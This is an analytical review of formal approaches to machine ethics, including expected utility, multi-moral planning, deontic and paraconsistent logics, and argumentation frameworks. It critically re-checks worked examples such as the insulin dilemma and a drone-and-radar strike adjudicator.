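For utilitarianism, the questions are whether the second outcome was better and whether the second action had the higher expected utility. The program picks an action with no attacked arguments. If there is none, it picks the action whose attacked outcomes have the lowest total probability.

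Their test case is a university library system that knows which book a student's classmates have borrowed. It can recommend the book the night before a test, which raises the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%, but there is a 5% chance that the others find out how the library used their data. The expected utilities in the table follow from these figures:

| What matters | Recommend | Ignore | Choice |
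|---|---|---|---|
| Passing (+1) | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−1) | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−5) | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |
| Passing (+1), and a rule against misusing data | 0.54 | 0.30 | Ignore |

In the last row, recommending the book always breaks the rule, so all its outcomes are attacked. Ignoring the book is attacked only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7, so the program ignores the book.

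The first three choices are the ones with the higher expected utility. If utilitarianism is the only theory and all utilities are on one scale, nothing can attack the action with the highest expected utility, because under the second question an attacking action must have a higher one. Every action with a lower expected utility has at least one outcome that is worse than the best action's best outcome, so it is attacked. Apart from ties, the method therefore gives the same answers as maximizing expected utility, the rule it was meant to improve on. It can differ only when a designer adds another theory or puts some utilities in a higher class, so that, for instance, no number of apples outweighs a holiday.

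The program also accepts probabilities in words, following a scale that Sherman Kent devised for intelligence reports. Unlike strength factors, these words stand for ranges of numbers. "Almost certainly not" means 7%, give or take 5 percentage points. If a fatal reaction to the painkiller will "almost certainly not" happen, the drug's expected utility is between +8 and −2. Because this range includes both positive and negative values, a program could at least report that the verdict is undecided.

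### Planning with several moral theories

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extend the method to sequences of actions. They start from a Markov decision process, in which each action leads from one state to others with known probabilities. The agent looks for a policy, which specifies what to do in every state at every time. In an ordinary process of this kind, a single reward measures how good a policy is. Their *Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process* replaces it with three things:

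- *moral considerations*, which record information such as the number of deaths or whether somebody broke the law, and specify how to combine it with probabilities;
- *moral theories*, which use these considerations to decide when one argument attacks another;
- a *rank* for each theory. A theory cannot attack a policy if a higher-ranked theory prefers that policy to the attacker's.

Theories of equal rank represent moral uncertainty.

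The example is an old dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. He can wait two hours for a delivery or take some from his neighbour Carla without her permission.

| Outcome | If Hal waits | If Hal steals |
|---|---|---|
| Both live | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Only Hal dies | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Only Carla dies | – | 0.15 |
| Both die | – | 0.10 |

If each death has a utility of −10, waiting has an expected utility of −8.4 and stealing has one of −5, so utilitarianism favours stealing. An absolute ban on theft favours waiting. If the two theories have equal rank, utilitarianism attacks the outcomes in which Hal waits and dies, which have a total probability of 0.84, and the ban attacks every outcome of stealing, with a total probability of 1. Hal should therefore wait, because the attacked outcomes of waiting have the lower total probability.

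The totals would be the same if Hal risked a headache instead of his life. Kolker and colleagues count only how probable the attacked outcomes are, so their method doesn't need to compare how bad a theft and a death are, but it also can't account for a death being much worse. Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman had earlier assigned each theory a degree of credence and combined the theories by voting. According to Kolker and colleagues, that approach has difficulty comparing theories that score actions with theories that only permit or forbid them.

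Another problem with the formula printed in the 2025 paper is that it counts every attacking argument separately. Stealing scores 3, because waiting has three possible histories (Hal survives, dies in the first hour or dies in the second) and each one attacks it. Waiting still scores 0.84, because only "both live" attacks it. But if we split "both live" into four outcomes that differ only in the weather, waiting scores 3.36, which is more than stealing, so Hal should steal. The paper's diagram avoids this problem by counting each theory at most once per outcome, which gives 0.84 for waiting and 1 for stealing.

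### What the planner chose

In their experiment, Kolker and colleagues divide a 200-minute wait into ten-minute steps. Without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying at each step and Carla has a 10% chance. Hal has a 20% chance of getting caught on the way to her house. He can also leave money for the insulin. One theory considers only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's. *Non-acceptability* is the total probability of attacked outcomes, summed over the theories.

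| Theories | Policy | Non-acceptability | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | 0.109 | 44.5 |
| Carla above Hal | Wait | 0 | 44.7 |
| Hal above Carla | Steal | 0 | 44.0 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on theft, all equal | Steal | 0.237 | 59.2 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on theft without compensation | Steal, leave the larger sum | 0.147 | 57.7 |

Hal steals in the fourth row, even though an equally ranked ban stopped him in the two-hour example. The difference seems to come from how likely the theft is. In the two-hour example, it was immediate and certain. In the fourth row, Hal dies or gets caught in most runs before he can steal anything, so the ban applies to few outcomes. Adding the ban raises non-acceptability by 0.128, which is exactly the chance that he survives two steps and does not get caught (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8).

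The last row fits the same pattern. The larger sum has a 30% chance of not covering the cost, and 0.128 × 0.3 is about 0.038, the difference between 0.147 and 0.109. (The published table ranks Carla's welfare below the other two theories in this run, but the figure fits equal ranks.)

The 0.109 in the first row must come from attacks based on the theory about Carla, in outcomes where the theft leaves her worse off. Kolker and colleagues suggest that it comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, but this cannot be right under their own rules. An attack requires a better policy, and stealing is already the best policy for Hal, so the theory that considers only his welfare cannot produce one.

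They also add a budget for non-moral costs. Without one, an ethical investment program might keep donating to charity until its owner went bankrupt. With a limit on Hal's costs, the planner chose the compromise that was best for Carla within the budget.

The planner first searches for policies that no other policy beats on every consideration, and then compares their arguments. The experiment had only 286 combinations of state and time, and in the runs without costs the planner examined 243 of them. A policy can have exponentially many histories, so Kolker and colleagues recommend the algorithm for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny. They suggest that sampling histories could make it faster.

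### Other proposals from 2025

A single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. A robot might estimate a 50% chance that a village has enough water either because two good reports disagree or because it has no reports. *NAEL* (Lerma and Peñaloza, 2025) uses subjective logic, which can represent this difference. Subjective logic gives each statement three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, that add up to 1. The disagreeing reports could give (0.5, 0.5, 0), while the lack of reports could give (0, 0, 1).

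NAEL combines these numbers with deontic logic and a neural network that predicts events. It chooses the action with the lowest *expected free energy*, roughly a measure of how far events are likely to depart from what agents expect and prefer, added up over all agents and the environment. In the main example, a program divides water between two communities and a wildlife sanctuary during a drought. Lerma and Peñaloza suggest that if the data from one community are very uncertain, its ethical priority may fall in proportion. This seems backwards, because a community with broken sensors may be the one in most trouble. Lerma and Peñaloza report no measurements, so it is unknown how the program would divide the water in practice.

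*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* deals with vagueness rather than uncertainty about what will happen. In fuzzy logic, "the risk to the patient is high" can be true to degree 0.7, which means that the risk fits the description "high" fairly well, not that harm has a 70% chance of occurring. Experts write rules that link the facts of a case to a level of risk and the level of risk to an action, and each rule has a certainty factor. After translating the rules into a Petri net, a program can look for missing, contradictory, circular or redundant rules, but it cannot check whether the experts chose the right degrees.

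Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, return to expected utility and include moral principles in the sum:

```
U(a)  =  sum over all c and e of   P(c) × P(e | c) × u(a | c, e)
```

Here *c* is a circumstance, such as a patient being in a critical condition, *e* is a principle, such as avoiding harm, and P(*e* | *c*) is the priority of that principle in that circumstance. The formula requires comparing utilities across principles, which Kolker and colleagues try to avoid. The probabilities of the circumstances also have to add up to 1, but a patient can have both a critical condition and a history of heart disease, which are two of the example circumstances.

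Upreti and colleagues list five theorems that an ethical reasoner should satisfy and outline how one might prove them. Two of them conflict if we apply them to the choice of action. One requires the reasoner to choose the action with the highest expected utility, and the other requires small changes in probability to make only small changes to the decision. The painkiller's expected utility is slightly positive if the chance of death is 9.9% and slightly negative if it is 10.1%, so a reasoner that maximises expected utility will give the drug in the first case and withhold it in the second.

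## Reasoning when duties, beliefs or reports conflict

Probabilities and grades of belief help a robot that knows too little. A robot can also have too much information, for example when two sensors disagree or two instructions clash, and in classical logic this is the worse problem. Suppose a care robot's records contain one entry on which a dose is due and another on which it is not. Four lines then prove that the robot may switch off a patient's life support:

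```
1. due                      first entry
2. ¬due                     second entry
3. due ∨ may_switch_off     from 1
4. may_switch_off           from 2 and 3
```

Line 3 is valid because "due or anything else" is true whenever "due" is true. Line 4 is valid because when at least one of two statements is true and one of them is false, the other must be true. Every statement therefore follows from a contradiction, a result logicians call *explosion*.

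### Two duties that cannot both be met

Standard deontic logic turns an ordinary clash of duties into a contradiction of this kind. Gupta and colleagues list its axioms, and three of them matter here:

- D: if *p* is obligatory, its opposite is not.
- K: if it is obligatory that *p* implies *q*, and *p* is obligatory, then *q* is obligatory.
- NEC: every theorem is obligatory.

Suppose the robot has promised to be with Ann at eight o'clock and also with Ben, who is in another room. If we count it as a theorem that nobody can be in two rooms at once, the derivation is:

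```
1. O ann              promise
2. O ben              promise
3. ann → ¬ben         nobody can be in two rooms at once
4. O(ann → ¬ben)      from 3, by NEC
5. O ¬ben             from 1 and 4, by K
6. ¬O ¬ben            from 2, by D
```

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other. People often make incompatible promises, but if we describe such a person in standard deontic logic, any statement can be proved.

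Deleting D does not solve the problem. Suppose the robot ought to wake a patient and also ought not to. K and NEC still let the conflict spread:

```
1. O wake
2. O ¬wake
3. O(wake → (¬wake → harm))    by NEC, since the inner formula is a theorem
4. O(¬wake → harm)             from 1 and 3, by K
5. O harm                      from 2 and 4, by K
```

The logic no longer contains a contradiction, but it obliges the robot to do everything, including harm.

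### Exceptions, priorities and weights

The most common repair is to let one duty defeat another. Defeasible deontic logic does this with rules that normally hold and a priority between them:

```
r1:  resting   ⇒  O ¬wake
r2:  dose_due  ⇒  O wake
r2 > r1
```

If the patient is resting and a dose is due, r2 defeats r1, and the only duty that follows is to wake her. Allowing rules to be defeated makes the logic non-monotonic, so the robot can never treat a duty as settled while new facts may still arrive. Someone must also supply the priority in the last line. Without it, the usual versions of the logic derive neither duty, and the robot is free to let her sleep even if the missed dose would kill her. The logic also derives nothing from a defeated duty, so if the robot ought to apologise for waking her, someone has to write another rule.

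Ganascia returned to conflicts between ethical rules in 2015, arguing that ethical reasoning is essentially non-monotonic and has to consider the known consequences of actions. Ganascia sketched one reasoner in answer set programming and another for BDI agents. Consequences are a natural source of priorities, but they must also be ranked, as in the earlier programs about lying to a murderer. Robin Hood ranks whole principles instead, and the aircraft agents rank ethical concerns when they compare plans. All these rankings require a designer to foresee which items could clash, and none of them reflects how badly an action violates each item.

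*Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) gives each norm a weight and measures how far an action falls short of it. A filter then looks for an action close to the one the robot proposed but with a smaller weighted total of violations. Conflicting norms don't cause a contradiction, because they only make the total positive.

The filter can still select a bad action. Suppose a norm for urgent deliveries, with weight 1, requires a speed of at least 2 metres per second, and a norm for the ward, with weight 3, allows at most 1. If the robot proposes 1.8 and the correction strength is 0.2, the filter outputs 1.6, which breaks both norms. The speed falls to 1, satisfying the ward norm, only if the correction strength is at least 0.8. The method also puts safety, privacy and fairness on one scale, so enough small gains in one can outweigh a grave violation of another.

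### Revising the duties

*Rightful Machines* (Wright, 2018) rejects the idea that an agent in a dilemma must violate one of its duties. Wright follows Kant in separating justice, which a state may enforce, from ethics, which it may not, and argues that machines should follow enforceable legal duties. Justice requires a system of rights and duties to be consistent, so if two strict legal duties conflict, the system is faulty and legislators and courts have to revise it.

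On this view, a survey of what people want a driverless car to do is largely irrelevant. Wright's example is an online experiment in which most participants wanted the car to spare five people rather than one, but also generally favoured the rich over the poor and the fit over the overweight. With some reservations, Wright proposes answer set programming for implementing consistent duties. Wright also criticises Ganascia's program about lying for not separating legal duties from ethical ones.

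The proposal explains well who should settle a conflict, but it gives little help when a conflict arises during a night shift and the robot must act immediately. If a robot has promised to go to both Ann and Ben at eight, it must choose between them long before a legislature can decide which promise it should keep.

### Tolerating the contradiction

Paraconsistent logics keep the contradictory statements but block explosion. Some do this by allowing a statement to be both true and false. If "due" is both, then "due" and "not due" are each true, and so is "due or may switch off". But "may switch off" can still be only false, so line 4 of the opening proof does not follow.

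The drawback is that people constantly rely on the rule used in line 4. If a robot knows the medicine is in the drawer or on the trolley and finds it is not in the drawer, it can no longer conclude that the medicine is on the trolley unless it also assumes that its information about the drawer is consistent.

Logics that tolerate conflicting duties have a similar problem. They can stop a conflict from implying "O harm" by restricting K, but this can also block useful inferences. For example, if the robot ought to give a drug by mouth or by injection, and ought not to inject it, it should conclude that it ought to give the drug by mouth. Some logics recover this inference by combining duties only if they are consistent with each other. A program then has to check for consistency, and in a logic with quantifiers no program can complete that check in every case.

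Tolerating a conflict also does not settle what the agent should do. A robot that both ought to wake the patient and ought not to wake her can reason safely about everything else, but it still needs a way to choose whether to wake her.

### Arguments that attack each other

Another approach is to treat each side of a conflict as an argument and work out which arguments remain undefeated. The philosopher John Pollock built an early program of this kind, OSCAR. As Bringsjord and colleagues describe it, OSCAR receives a formula to establish and a set of statements with strengths between 0 and 1. The strengths are not probabilities, which Pollock rejected. An argument can defeat a statement if the argument relies only on stronger statements.

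Pollock distinguished two ways to defeat an argument. Suppose a bed sensor indicates that a patient is awake. A nurse's report that the patient is asleep *rebuts* the argument from the sensor, because it supports the opposite conclusion. A log showing that the sensor is broken *undercuts* the argument, because it removes the reason for thinking the patient is awake without being evidence that the patient is asleep.

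ASPIC+, a framework by Sanjay Modgil and Henry Prakken, builds arguments from strict rules, which guarantee their conclusions, and defeasible rules, which create only a presumption. An opponent can attack an uncertain premise, a defeasible step or the conclusion of such a step, and preferences determine which attacks succeed. The framework then uses Phan Minh Dung's method, which represents arguments as points and successful attacks as arrows. The arguments in an acceptable set do not attack one another, and they counterattack any outside argument that attacks one of them.

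Trevor Bench-Capon's value-based frameworks add the values that arguments promote. An attack fails if the audience ranks the value of the attacked argument above that of the attacker. Take Hal, who needs Carla's insulin to survive:

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A: Hal may take the insulin, because he will die without it | Life | B |
| B: Hal may not take it, because it belongs to Carla | Property | A |
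| C: Hal can compensate Carla | Property | B |

Without C, an audience that ranks life above property accepts A, and an audience with the opposite ranking accepts B. With C added, its attack on B succeeds for both audiences because B and C promote the same value. Both audiences then accept A, although they still disagree about which value matters more.

*Dialogues on Moral Theories* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2018) presents a framework in which agents state their own norms and search through dialogue for a moral theory that all can accept. The dialogues can apply criteria such as impartiality and maximin, which favours the option whose worst outcome is best.

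### The case against these systems

Bringsjord and his co-authors find all three systems insufficient by their own list of seven requirements. They first complain that OSCAR has no inference rules for its non-deductive arguments, but in the same discussion they credit it with using Pollock's "coarse-grained" rules for defeasible reasoning. They may mean that these rules are not detailed enough, which is a milder criticism. They also object that OSCAR is limited to first-order logic and so cannot handle beliefs about beliefs soundly. This limitation is real, at least if a programmer treats "believes" as an ordinary predicate.

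In 2024, Bringsjord and colleagues repeated the objection that ASPIC+'s defeasible rules conflict with the requirement that a machine be able to check every step. This objection confuses checking that a step follows a rule with guaranteeing that its conclusion is true. A program can check whether a step correctly applies the rule "if the camera shows a person, presumably a person is there", just as it can check a deduction, but the conclusion may still be false because the camera is faulty. Their own rule for inferring a graded belief from perception is defeasible in the same sense.

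Critics are right that value-based frameworks ignore the internal structure of arguments. In the insulin case, the framework accepts argument C with no check on whether Hal has any money. A designer could address this by building the arguments in a system like ASPIC+ and attaching values to them afterwards. The critics also reject the usual method of resolving conflicts, which is to select arguments that do not attack each other. They propose instead an agent that receives the conflicting reports and decides between them.

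### Two drones and a radar

In a 2021 scenario by Bringsjord and colleagues, a NATO squad has intelligence that terrorists are using an old hospital to prepare an attack. Civilians may still be inside. To determine whether the squad may destroy the building, an adjudicator program applies the doctrine of double effect. Bringsjord and colleagues treat four of the doctrine's five clauses as settled by background knowledge, so the program checks only whether the net benefit exceeds a threshold γ.

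The strike is assigned a utility of γ if there are attackers and no civilians inside, 0 if there are no attackers, and −γ if there are civilians. The clause requires a utility greater than γ, so read strictly, the strike would fail it even in the best case, which was presumably meant to pass.

The reports arrive one at a time:

1. A high-altitude drone detects nobody and concludes that the building is empty. The strike would therefore fail the clause.
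2. A low-altitude drone scans somebody walking through a doorway. A bug makes it record the person as both inside and not inside, and the adjudicator treats it as withholding judgement.
3. A soldier's wall-penetrating radar detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon. On this report, the strike would pass.
4. After a software patch, the low-altitude drone looks through a window and identifies the men as civilians with a car engine. The strike would fail.

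The second report raises the problem of explosion again. In its simple calculus, an agent comes to believe whatever follows from its earlier beliefs. A drone with a contradictory belief should therefore believe both that the strike passes and that it fails, rather than withhold judgement. A fuller calculus in the appendix restricts this belief rule, apparently so that agents cannot reason from inconsistent premises.

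To grade its belief, the adjudicator compares what the other agents believe. In words, the definitions are:

| Grade | The adjudicator holds φ at this grade if |
|---|---|
| 1 | it believes that at least one other agent believes φ |
| 2 | φ has grade 1, and believing φ is more reasonable than withholding judgement |
| 3 | φ has grade 2, and believing φ is more reasonable than believing ¬φ |
| 4 | it believes that every agent believes φ |

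Bringsjord et al. report that the grade of φ, the statement that the strike fails the clause, goes from 3 to 2 to 1 and back to 3. They conclude that the strike does not comply with double effect.

### Do the grades follow?

Everything depends on the meaning of "more reasonable". The prose explains that φ is more reasonable than ψ if more agents believe it. The printed formula is different:

```
for every agent that believes ψ,
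there is an agent that believes φ
```

(For withholding, replace "believes ψ" with "withholds judgement on ψ".) One believer of φ is enough to satisfy the formula, however many agents believe ψ, because the formula does not require a different believer of φ for each believer of ψ. The high-altitude drone believes throughout that the strike fails, so by this definition the grade never drops below 3.

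The table compares the published grades with three ways of calculating them. The counts show the number of agents who believe the strike fails, who withhold judgement, and who believe it passes.

| Report | Counts | Published | Printed formula | Strict majority | Strict majority, grades 2 and 3 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High drone | 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Faulty low drone | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
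| Radar | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Repaired low drone | 2, 0, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A strict count of the agents, as the prose suggests, still gives the wrong grade after the second report. One agent believes that the strike fails and one withholds judgement, so the count is tied. Believing is therefore not more reasonable than withholding, and the grade falls straight to 1.

The last column matches the published grades exactly. It swaps the comparisons for grades 2 and 3, restoring the order that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used for a single agent in 2017. Most likely, the group calculated the grades with a strict count and the older order, and the 2021 definitions contain two errors.

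The error in the formula leaves the adjudicator with no basis for its final verdict. Once the radar has reported, one agent believes that the strike passes, and the printed formula gives this belief grade 3 as well. The adjudicator then holds contradictory beliefs at the same grade.

In the corrected version, "the strike fails" and "the strike passes" both have grade 1 after the radar's report. Bringsjord and his co-authors do not state what grade the adjudicator needs before it may approve a strike, or what it should recommend in a tie.

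### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The final grade depends on two reports that cannot both be true. The high-altitude drone believes the strike fails because nobody is inside, and the repaired drone believes it fails because civilians are inside. The radar and the repaired drone both detected people, so the high-altitude drone is almost certainly wrong. If the adjudicator discarded the high-altitude drone's report, one agent would remain on each side and the grade would fall to 1.

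Breaking the verdict down into separate questions makes the problem clearer:

| Question | High drone | Radar | Repaired low drone | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is anyone inside? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are there attackers inside? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Are there civilians inside? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Does the strike pass the clause? | No | Yes | No | No |

According to the majority, there are people in the building who are neither attackers nor civilians. Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers are inconsistent if everyone inside must be one or the other. With a strict count, the adjudicator would hold all three of the majority's answers about the building at grade 3.

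Refusing the strike is still the right recommendation, but the better reason is that a working camera detected civilians. This would be a good reason even if ten other sensors had missed them.

### Arrow's theorem and judgement aggregation

Critics told Bringsjord and his co-authors that a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow makes such an adjudicator impossible. Arrow considered voters who each rank at least three options. He proved that no rule can turn every possible combination of their rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions:

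- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank X and Y.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

They make two replies. One is that the theorem's last condition does not hold because the adjudicator is essentially a dictator, though they would rather call it a "philosopher king". But the dictator in Arrow's theorem is one of the voters, whereas the adjudicator calculates a result from the voters' reports. It therefore corresponds to the voting rule, and the theorem is about what such rules can do. The group itself had likened the adjudicator to Arrow's aggregation function a year earlier, in a paper on driverless cars.

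Their other reply, that the agents send statements and arguments rather than preferences, is correct and sufficient. The drones and the radar answer a yes-or-no question rather than ranking three or more options, and for such a question a simple majority meets all of Arrow's conditions.

Results by Franz Dietrich and Christian List are more relevant, because they concern yes-or-no judgements on connected statements, like those about the building. A usual condition in this field is that the group's judgement on each statement depends only on the members' judgements on that statement. Bringsjord and his co-authors answer that their agents must justify any claims they make, and that the adjudicator can disregard a claim if a competing one has a stronger argument.

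A rule of that kind would indeed escape, because it breaks the condition. An adjudicator could reject "nobody is inside" based on the camera's evidence and then reconsider everything that depended on it. They also claim that their scenario shows this, but it does not. The grades are defined by the number of believers, without reference to arguments. The scenario avoids an inconsistent result only because the adjudicator grades a single statement and ignores the underlying disagreement.

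Awad, Booth and colleagues (2015), in *Judgement aggregation in multi-agent argumentation*, study how to combine several opinions on which arguments to accept, reject or leave undecided. Bringsjord and his co-authors set this work aside because it does not use the internal structure of arguments, but their own grades do not use that structure either, which weakens their case against it.

### How much of it ran

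ShadowProver's run times of 2.87 to 3.82 seconds cover the adjudicator's reasoning about each agent's beliefs, with a separate input for each report.

Bringsjord and his co-authors acknowledge that they implemented only part of the reasoning. Their general method has four steps: choose an ethical theory, automate the proofs, build the reasoning into a robot's operating system, and install that system in a physical robot. They say only the first step is complete for this scenario.

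### From counting agents to weighing evidence

*Adjudication of Symbolic & Connectionist Arguments in Autonomous-Driving AI* (Giancola, Bringsjord and colleagues, 2020) resolves conflicts between arguments by strength of belief. It discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software kept changing its classification of her and discarded the record of her movement each time. It began braking 0.2 seconds before impact.

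They imagine two reasoners in the car. One discards the record, as the real software did, and believes at grade 1 that there is no need to brake. The other keeps it and believes at grade 2 that the car must brake. The second belief is stronger, so it prevails. Simplified versions of the two proofs took 0.35 and 0.32 seconds, which they estimate would have left the car about 4.85 seconds to avoid her. They state that no automated reasoner yet had the elements needed to generate the full proofs.

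The higher grade is sensible because that belief rests on several observations and the other on single ones. But the strength of a belief is a poor guide to action when one possible mistake is much more serious than the other. If the grades were reversed, the adjudicator would let the car drive on, even though a death is far worse than an unnecessary stop.

In *Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents* (2023), Giancola develops these grades further and implements them in a reasoner called ShadowAdjudicator. Bringsjord and colleagues applied the reasoner to the Monty Hall problem in 2024. In this problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door to reveal a donkey, then lets the contestant switch. Switching wins two times out of three, but most people believe it makes no difference.

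The argument for switching covers every possible location of the prize, and its conclusion gets the grade "evident". The argument for staying contains a step supported only by the fact that many people assert it. Such support can justify a belief at most at the grade "more likely than not". This is a clear improvement on 2021, when a majority of two to one was enough for grade 3.

The 2024 paper also revisits the building in a simulated grid world. The question is now whether the people inside pose a threat, not whether a strike is permissible:

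| What the sensors perceive | Verdict in 2024 |
|---|---|
| The high-altitude drone sees only the building | Undecided |
| Dust blocks the low-altitude drone's camera | Undecided |
| Radar detects two men near a suspicious device | A threat is more likely than not |
| The camera identifies the device as a car engine | A threat is unlikely |

The high-altitude drone no longer concludes that the building is empty because it failed to see anyone, so the final verdict does not rest on incompatible reports. The adjudicator also gives the camera priority over the radar. This priority is supplied as background knowledge, like the priorities in defeasible deontic logic, and has the same weakness. If the men hid a bomb inside an engine casing, they would fool the camera, and the adjudicator would still trust it over the radar.

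*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) uses a language model as the adjudicator. The model scores each challenge and each rebuttal from 0 to 1 for logic and for ethics, under a logical and an ethical system that the experimenter selects. The experimenter also sets the weights of the two scores and a threshold for the verdict. The adjudicator has no access to the debaters' personas, so that its verdicts reflect the arguments and not who made them.

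Suppose a challenger scores 0.9 for logic and 0.3 for ethics, and a defender scores 0.5 and 0.8. If logic has a weight of 0.8 and ethics 0.2, the challenger's weighted total is higher, 0.78 to 0.56. Swapping the weights puts the defender ahead, 0.74 to 0.42. Varying the weights shows how much a verdict depends on them, but someone who thinks the challenger deserved more than 0.3 for ethics has no derivation to check.
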